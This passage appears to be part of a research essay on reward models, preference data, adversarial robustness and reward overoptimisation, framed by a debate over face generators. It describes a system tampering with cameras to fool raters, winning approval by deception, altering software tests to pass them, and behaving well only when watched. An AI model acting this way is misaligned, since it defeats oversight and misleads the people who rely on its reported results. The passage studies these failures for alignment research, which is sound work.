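| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, low end used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so a single kind of label was not enough. Using the low end of the range penalised answers that raters would judge differently under the two standards. This rule halved the ordinary model's failures but lowered helpfulness by two points. It suits cases where disagreement is a sign of danger, but it would also penalise the grant answer if that answer divided people more than the essay answer did.

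Minority preferences also concern ordinary matters such as layout. In the Community Alignment data, answers in paragraphs lost far more often than answers in bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that such mismatches add up. If 70% of people agree with the majority on each of three unrelated matters, such as formality, length and layout, only 34% agree with it on all three, so an answer that matched the majority on each would still be wrong in some respect for about two thirds of people.

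Reward models often judge answers badly even when users state their preferences. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains four answers to each of 1,097 requests, differing in style and technical detail, and several versions of the request, each making a different answer the right one. The best of 24 reward models ranked 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and chose the right answer from all four 49% of the time, compared with 25%. Language models wrote the answers and the requests, so the results may not match real users' preferences exactly. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests the preferences of individual users, no model reached 76% in any subject area. Reward models may therefore miss what a particular person wants even when they judge general quality well.

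When people are divided on a question, the tester should compare the whole distribution of preferences, not only the most common answer. *Demographic Pluralism* found that ordinary prompting put too much probability on one answer to such questions. Its own method spread the probability more accurately, while still concentrating it on one answer when people mostly agreed. Testing both kinds of question would catch a model that predicts disagreement on everything.

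### Preferences that no answer expresses

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to everyday requests, some of which reflected opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reason. The researchers scored the values in people's choices and in the answers of 21 language models on the same two scales. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the region that the models' English answers covered.

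The usual way to collect comparisons is to draw several answers from a model at random. When the researchers drew four answers this way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. Most comparisons therefore could not show whether a person wanted such an answer. Asking one model to write four answers that reflected diverse values raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, so the models could express these values but usually did not by default.

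This method produced the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from the five countries. In training tests, models learned a wider range of preferences from comparisons of one model's deliberately varied answers than from comparisons of random answers by 21 models. Before paying raters, a tester can check for the problem by listing the values that matter and counting how many sets of answers differ on each.

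Newer datasets cover more countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) converted answers from a survey of 92 countries into artificial comparisons, and released about 500,000 of them for 20 countries. Training on this dataset reduced the error in matching a country's values by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. But the dataset can't represent values that the survey didn't cover, and the artificial scenarios may introduce patterns from the model that wrote them.

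### Outcomes that raters cannot see

Some omissions would remain even if the raters were numerous, representative and careful. In a 2022 reply to Grace's essay, the AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein gave an example from a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to reveal what it has learned about the world. In the example, a system has tampered with all the sensors people use to monitor it, so everything looks fine when it is not.

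Suppose a system's job is to protect a diamond. In one outcome, the diamond is still in its room. In the other, a thief has taken it and the system has made the cameras show it in place. Raters see the same pictures in both cases and choose each outcome half the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(50/50) = 0. More comparisons would not change that. If the fake pictures were slightly clearer and 55% of raters chose them, the theft would score about 0.2 higher than keeping the diamond safe. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the held-out labels also come from raters who saw only the pictures.

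Jenner and Treutlein conclude that even a perfect prediction of what people would choose in every comparison would not be safe to maximise. They accept that some errors are harmless. Suppose a learned score *U*′ never differs from the true value *U* by more than ε. Let *s*′ be the outcome with the highest learned score and *s*\* the outcome that is truly best. Then

$$U(s') \ge U'(s')-\varepsilon \ge U'(s^*)-\varepsilon \ge U(s^*)-2\varepsilon$$

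so choosing by the learned score loses at most 2ε. Grace's expectation of small errors throughout would be reassuring if it meant errors of this kind. In the sensor case, the learned score may be accurate almost everywhere, but it is wrong by the whole value of the diamond when someone has tampered with the cameras.

The argument assumes that something pushes towards the high-scoring outcome. Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that things might turn out fine in practice, because a system trained with a reward signal may not adopt that signal as its goal.

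Faces don't raise this difficulty, because everything that makes a drawing a face is visible in the drawing. In his debate with Erdil, Fernandez said that people can judge drawings of faces almost flawlessly but can't judge every action a system takes in the world, and Erdil agreed that this was an important difference. The success of face generators is therefore evidence that models can learn what people judge well, but it isn't evidence that people's judgements are good enough to teach models everything else.

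Between these extremes are tasks, such as law and programming, where raters can't see an answer's quality at a glance but somebody can check it. On *LegalRewardBench* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked 86.85% of legal answers correctly, and giving models a reference answer improved results significantly. *Skill-RM* found a similar benefit on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers. Access to references and question-specific checks raised the score from 82.1% to 89.7%. But simply adding general guidance and other material to the judge's prompt lowered its average over three benchmarks from 83.9% to 81.0%, so extra information helps only if the judge uses it well.

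A tester can measure how much raters miss by using cases where the truth is known but hidden from the raters. For example, they could collect pairs of computer programs that both pass the visible tests, but only one of which passes a hidden set. If the reward model agrees with raters 90% of the time but picks the program that passes the hidden tests only 55% of the time, it has learned the raters' judgements well, and those judgements are the main limit on its accuracy. This method works only where someone can establish the truth, so it can't cover cases where every available sensor is compromised.

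### Knowing values and acting on them

In "Magical Categories" (2008), Yudkowsky argued that developers could not teach a machine an idea such as "good" simply by giving it labelled examples. He was criticising a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make that happiness the basic goal of more capable machines. Yudkowsky predicted that such a system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a machine better than people at reading expressions would not make such a crude mistake.

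Some later writers argue that machine learning has undermined Yudkowsky's position. He called the real problem "one of communication", because no set of examples could fully mark the boundary of "good". He also mocked the idea of learning to play chess by training a neural network on winning and losing games. AlphaGo later came close to doing this for Go. One of its networks learned from expert games and from games against itself, and it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program, without searching ahead.

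Current models also recognise many ordinary moral distinctions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested five reward models on short stories in which one action follows a social norm and another breaks it, without telling the models the norm. The models scored the acceptable action higher in 88% to 95% of stories. Writers on this side of the dispute also argue that if values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, a system should acquire them long before it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

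The opposing side replies that the doubt was whether a very capable system would act on its understanding of what people want, since nobody doubted that it would have that understanding. A swindler may understand a victim's wishes perfectly and use that knowledge only to predict what the victim will believe. On this view, a system that describes human values accurately may likewise not act on them, and improving the description doesn't change its goals.

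Both sides can find support in the 2008 essay and the discussion around it. The remark about communication suggests that Yudkowsky thought teaching the concept was a large part of the problem, and one of his defenders conceded that Yudkowsky had probably been surprised by how well models pick up human concepts. But in the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky distinguished between what people approve of and what they would want if they knew the true facts. A system could learn the first from people's behaviour, including how to win approval by deception, without working out the second. The sensor case raises the same problem, and models' success with short moral stories doesn't resolve it, because those stories state all the relevant facts.

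The evidence from reward models favours the first side on whether ordinary values can be learned from examples. It has little bearing on whether a system will act on those values, since a reward model only scores the answers it receives. To test that, a developer has to compare a system's judgements with its conduct. For example, the developer can ask the system whether it would be acceptable to pass a software test by altering the test, then give it the chance to do so in a separate trial, without comment. If the system condemns the shortcut in the first trial and takes it in the second, it had the relevant knowledge and did not act on it. Condemning the shortcut and then not taking it is weaker evidence, because a system with other aims, the exception Grace made to her own argument, might behave well only when it expected someone to check.

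## How good samples differ from robust scoring

A reward model can agree with people on 90% of ordinary comparisons and still give its highest score to an answer that nobody would want. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the score. The bad answer may never come up if the reward model only ranks answers that a chatbot would have written anyway, but training the chatbot to score as high as possible is in effect a search for that answer.

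### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Fidelity is an average over typical items, so rare failures hardly change it. Clean accuracy, a classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images, is the same kind of average.

Adversarial robustness depends on the worst input near each test item. In the standard test for images, an attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier gets credit for an image only if no permitted change makes it give the wrong label. For a classifier *f* and test images *x* with correct labels *y*, its robust accuracy is

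$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\right]$$

δ is the attacker's change, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the bracket is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without the minimum, the formula gives clean accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that nobody can try every permitted change. Testers instead run a set of strong attack programs, usually AutoAttack, and count the images the classifier still gets right. A better attack could lower this count, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

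Small changes can have large effects because they add up. Suppose a score adds half of the 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32 image and subtracts the other half. If a tester moves each value up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically shifts by about 1.7, so a tester who tried only random noise would conclude that the score was stable. An attacker who knows which values are added and which are subtracted can shift the score by 96 with changes of the same size. One long-standing explanation of adversarial inputs is that neural networks behave like such a sum when the input changes only slightly.

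A model can perform well on average without being robust. An ordinary classifier that Salvatore and colleagues examined labelled 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none under adversarial attack. Similarly, a GAN can generate excellent faces even if its discriminator is easy to fool. A robust model may also be unable to generate good samples. For example, a classifier that relies on a few coarse shapes could withstand every permitted change to an image without being able to generate one.

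### How robust the best image classifiers are

Robust classifiers mostly come from adversarial training, which attacks the training images at every step and trains the network on the altered versions. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with the best ordinary ones. The table gives his figures for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. For ImageNet, where the permitted change to each image is half as large, it gives figures for the most robust of four leading classifiers that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

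| Images | Best ordinary classifier, clean accuracy | Robust classifier, clean accuracy | Robust classifier, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 79.7% | 62.3% |

After about a decade of research, a leading classifier still got a quarter of the attacked CIFAR-10 images wrong, although it had only ten kinds of object to choose from. Its accuracy on unattacked images was also about six points lower than an ordinary network's. Part of that gap may reflect differences in network design, but Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 points even against ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The newest models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, so a later one may do better.

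Robust accuracy improves slowly with scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. From a formula fitted to the results, they predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs common at the time.

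Part of the limit on robust accuracy comes from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer showed the original object clearly, and in 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rose from about 90% to 96%, leaving a gap of 17 points. The estimate for people is rough because it assumes that they would get every other image right.

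Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, used an easier kind of attack that requires no knowledge of the network, such as laying coloured shapes over a photograph. Across 36 classifiers, the attacks' success rate was about 3 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and about 13 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures partly measure the same effect. The best model still failed on 10.3% of the images it had originally labelled correctly. Six people shown photographs covered by such shapes stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, though they had only ten labels to choose from.

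### The most face-like image

The debate about Grace's portraits centred on the difference between sampling and scoring. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to her that he would be impressed when the image a system rated most face-like looked human. One commenter found this confused, because face generators don't work by maximising a score for faces. The commenter took the most face-like image to be the one made from the most probable latent, the list of random numbers that a generator turns into a picture. Those numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. The commenter posted the picture that StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN, made from that list, and it showed an ordinary human face.

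A generator is likely to produce a good image from an all-zeros input, which is an extreme form of truncation. BigGAN, for example, takes 128 random numbers, and Reznik and colleagues calculate that a typical list of them lies about 11.3 units from zero. A good image from the all-zeros input shows that the generator works near the center of its input range, but it doesn't test any score.

Defenders of Soares answered that a planning system needs the outcome with the highest score. One of them compared this to writing an essay. The most probable essay is perhaps a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated. Someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one the best judge would rate highest, so the judge has to be reliable even for essays unlike any it has seen. On this view, a face generator corresponds to a model that samples plausible futures, and the discriminator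 corresponds to a score for futures.

Salvatore and colleagues later ran a test similar to Soares's on classifiers for animals and vehicles. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed, for example, a cat. With an ordinary network, the results looked like noise, as did the images that Chen optimised to beat real photographs on FID. By one measure of effective dimension, the images the network accepted varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in about 10. The researchers propose that small changes fool networks because so many images are classified as cats that almost any picture is close to one of them.

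Their results for 18 networks support the explanation, because the more robust networks gave high confidence to a narrower range of images. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the search produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but the images for its other classes looked like noise. The search stopped as soon as confidence passed 90%, so these are images the network classifies confidently, not necessarily the ones it scores highest. The results still support Soares's expectation for ordinary classifiers, and suggest it would hold less well for more robust ones.

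In their reply to Grace, Jenner and Treutlein also object that a face generator shows a model can sample from an existing distribution, but there are no examples of better-than-human work to learn from. They say the obvious way to exceed human performance is to optimise against a discriminator, but present systems don't withstand such optimisation. The objection is sound for a model that only imitates. A developer could do better than typical human work by drawing many samples and keeping the best, but would need a way to recognise the best one.

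### Guidance as a score held in check

Guided diffusion combines a generator with a score. In the version that uses a classifier, each step of noise removal moves the image towards higher values of

$$\log p(x) + w\,\log p(\text{face}\mid x)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the generator's probability for the image, *p*(face | *x*) is the classifier's confidence that it shows a face, and *w* is the guidance strength. The first term penalises images unlike the training data, which keeps the search away from patterns that fool the classifier.

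Suppose a portrait is ten billion times more probable under the generator than some noise pattern, and the classifier gives the portrait a confidence of 0.99 and the pattern 0.9999. The pattern scores higher overall only if the classifier's weight *w* is above about 2,300, far more than any useful setting. The classifier has so little effect here because its confidence can't exceed 1, which leaves the pattern little room to score above the portrait.

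A reward has no such ceiling. When developers train a chatbot on a reward *r* with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, a worthless answer that was ten billion times less probable than a good one becomes the more probable of the two if the reward model scores it 24 points higher. A participant in the debate reported a similar effect in planning systems built on diffusion models. Turning up the score produced plans that scored better but looked less realistic.

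Holding a system close to its training data also limits what it can achieve. One defender of Soares's position predicted that if a developer trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then guided it with a face classifier, good faces would be very hard or impossible to obtain and the results would look nightmarish. Nobody in the exchange ran the experiment. A fair test would also have to exclude statues, drawings and animals' faces, because these could teach the model most of what it needs. The result would bear on Jenner and Treutlein's objection, because good futures may also be unlike anything in the training data. An opponent replied that a planner can learn unusual plans by retraining on its own results.

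### Choosing the best of many samples

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a developer draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that an answer's score *S* is its true value *V* plus an independent error *E*, and that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of an answer with score *s* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

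because half of the spread in scores comes from the error. The table gives the averages for different numbers of samples.

| Samples drawn | Score of the chosen answer | True value of the chosen answer | True value of the best answer drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers scores 5.4, but its true value is only 2.7. A perfect judge would have found one with a true value of 3.9. The score is an unreliable measure of an answer's value, but it is still useful for choosing among answers, and drawing more samples always helps.

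The outcome is very different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which has a single central peak like a bell curve, but whose tail shrinks only as 1/*e*² for an error of size *e*. With this error, an answer that scores 3 has an expected value of about 0.71, and one that scores 10 about 0.20. For a large score *s*, the expected value is close to 2/*s*. The highest score among 10,000 answers is typically about 4,600, so the expected value of that answer is about 0.0004 higher than that of an answer picked at random.

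Under a bell curve, a very high score is far more likely to come from a moderately large value plus a moderately large error than from one enormous error. Under a Cauchy distribution, a single enormous error is the most likely cause, so the winning score gives almost no information about value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a general result of this kind: as the tail of the error becomes heavier relative to that of the true goal, strong selection first becomes useless and then harmful, meaning that selecting harder lowers the expected value.

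*Whether or Where?* (2026) cites Kwa and colleagues (2024), who analyze the corresponding problem in reward training. They call it catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Penalizing the KL divergence from the original model doesn't prevent it. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a trillion and an erroneous score of one million. If training raises its probability to one in a thousand, the average score rises by 1,000 and the divergence is only about 0.02 nats, but the other 99.9% of answers are no better than before.

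Best-of-*n* sampling is safer here because it can only choose an answer that the model has drawn, and 10,000 draws would almost never include that one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that under best-of-*n* the score grows no faster than a power of log *n* if its tail is not too heavy. The theorem limits the score's growth but doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer is good.

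### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how real reward models behave under optimization pressure. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then used a small model's score to select answers or train a language model, and checked the results with the gold model.

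The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and data. For best-of-*n*, the true gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples per request, then checked that it held for 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons delayed the decline, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from the optimisation but didn't overoptimise noticeably more.

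Gao and colleagues note that the example with two bell curves can't produce this result, because in that example the true value always rises with the score. Either the errors had heavier tails, or the optimisation reached kinds of answers that the reward model scored wrongly in some other way.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also described the results of later methods that train a chatbot directly on human comparisons. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

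More recent work explains how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled training as a choice among answers whose values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that the gain over the original model can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a request. As a check, choosing the best of 10,000 answers has a KL divergence of 8.2 nats, for which the formula allows a gain of at most 4.05σ. A perfect judge reaches 3.9σ, close to that limit.

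The formula implies that, when data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, so a developer with 10,000 would need about 10¹⁶. Aouad and colleagues tested the same square-root pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. The researchers advise developers to increase the permitted divergence only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A model supplied the judgements in these experiments, as in those from 2022, so the results leave out mistakes that people would make.

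Ordinary training methods produced the decline in the reward-model experiments, which contradicts one commenter's claim in the debate about faces that more optimisation makes outcomes worse only in contrived situations. But a decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly. It also cites work showing that the true value can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In one of its cases, a prompt change raised a measure called "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

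### Low average error and large regret

Regret is the difference between the value of the best available choice and the value of the choice made. A score with low average error can still lead to large regret. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability from the original model | True acceptability | Score |
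|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On answers drawn from the original model, the score correlates with acceptability at 0.88, so it would look good in a test on typical answers. But the worst answer, C, gets the highest score. A developer who maximises the score therefore gets an acceptability of 0.4 when 0.9 was available, a regret of 0.5.

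With the same numbers, best-of-*n* sampling first raises acceptability and then lowers it. Average acceptability is 0.74 with one sample and 0.84 with four, because C rarely appears and A usually scores higher than B. It falls back to 0.73 with 20 samples and to 0.47 with 100. Over the same range, the average score, which is all the developer sees, rises throughout, from 0.55 to 0.64.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. A low enough average error on test data guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error, however small, optimising the learned reward leads to large regret under some realistic data distributions. They showed that similar problems remain when training penalises distance from the original model.

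If the average error is *e* and an answer makes up a share *q* of the test data, the error on that answer is at most *e*/*q*. When every answer has a share of at least *q*, the bound for small uniform errors therefore limits regret to 2*e*/*q*. With an average error of 0.001 and three answers that each have a share of at least 2%, regret is at most 0.1. If the rarest answers have a share of one in a million, the bound is 2,000, which is uninformative when scores range from 0 to 1. Real chatbots have vast numbers of answers rarer than that. More data from the same distribution also doesn't help if the raters were fooled, as when a system has tampered with the cameras.

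A developer therefore can't judge from held-out accuracy alone how hard it is safe to optimise. A better check is to choose the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 answers by score and have careful raters judge each winner. If the ratings stop improving between 100 and 1,000, further selection is wasted or harmful. *Whether or Where?* proposes a related method that uses a small audited set to estimate how true quality changes with an answer's rank by score, then uses that estimate to decide how many samples to draw. These checks are valid only up to the amount of optimisation the developer has tried.

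### Where generators and scorers come closer together

A generator can also serve as a classifier. The developer estimates how probable an image would be under each label, then chooses the label with the highest probability after allowing for how common each label is. With a diffusion model, this means adding noise to the image and finding which label helps the network estimate that noise most accurately. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the labels, so it can succeed by relying on a shortcut, such as grass behind cows, whereas a generative classifier has to model the whole image.

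*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones on realistic tests in which the images differed from the training data, and reported advantages on images similar to the training data too. However, labelling an image took an impractical amount of computation, especially with diffusion models. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) found that a classifier built from the diffusion model DiT beat all but one of the ordinary classifiers on sketches, but two other kinds of generative classifier showed no such advantage. Generative classifiers also did better than ResNets, a common type of network, on ImageNet-A, but its photographs were chosen because a ResNet got them wrong, so the comparison favours any other design.

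The unusual images in these tests weren't chosen to fool the classifier under test, so the tests don't measure worst-case accuracy. A generative classifier that reports only which label fits best can also be confident about an image that fits no label well. Suppose a noise pattern has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ as a face and 10⁻⁹⁰³ as anything else. The classifier would be 99.9% confident that the pattern was a face, although it is a very unlikely example of one. To notice this, the developer has to check the probabilities themselves as well as their ratio.

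Training on good samples can also make an ordinary scorer more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier entirely on generated images and reached 71.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, beating the previous record. They also found that training images with a lower FID gave better results. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improved both clean and robust accuracy by also having the classifier learn from a diffusion model's internal representations. Progress in generation can therefore carry over to scoring, but only partly, since classifiers are still less robust than people.

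Optimising against a scorer doesn't always produce noise. In 2025, Stanislav Fort and Jonathan Whitaker adjusted images to raise CLIP's score for how well they matched a caption. CLIP had no adversarial training, but they got natural-looking pictures by making the changes at many resolutions at once. When Salvatore and colleagues, including Fort, adjusted the pixels directly, they got noise from CLIP, even for a string of gibberish. CLIP evidently contains a lot of information about real images, but it also gives high scores to noise, so the result depends on how the images are adjusted.

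Reznik and colleagues used a generator to keep their search among recognisable images. They adjusted BigGAN's random numbers and its mixture of two labels until one robust classifier confidently chose one label and another chose the other. This gave 1,008 images, and 60 people chose between the two labels for each image they saw. A person's choice matched the majority of other people 85% to 87% of the time, whereas each of the four classifiers matched people 49% to 51%.

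The second figure is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks. The two classifiers always chose opposite labels, so exactly one of them agreed with any given person, and their average had to be 50%. The agreement among people is more informative, because it means that on most of the images one of the two robust classifiers was clearly wrong about something people could recognise. Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

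The same method would give a fairer version of Soares's test. A developer could search a face generator for the images that a face scorer rates highest, then ask people whether those images look human and how they compare with random samples. If people rated the top-scoring images no better than the random ones, the scorer would be no use for choosing among good faces, even if every image were still recognisably a face.
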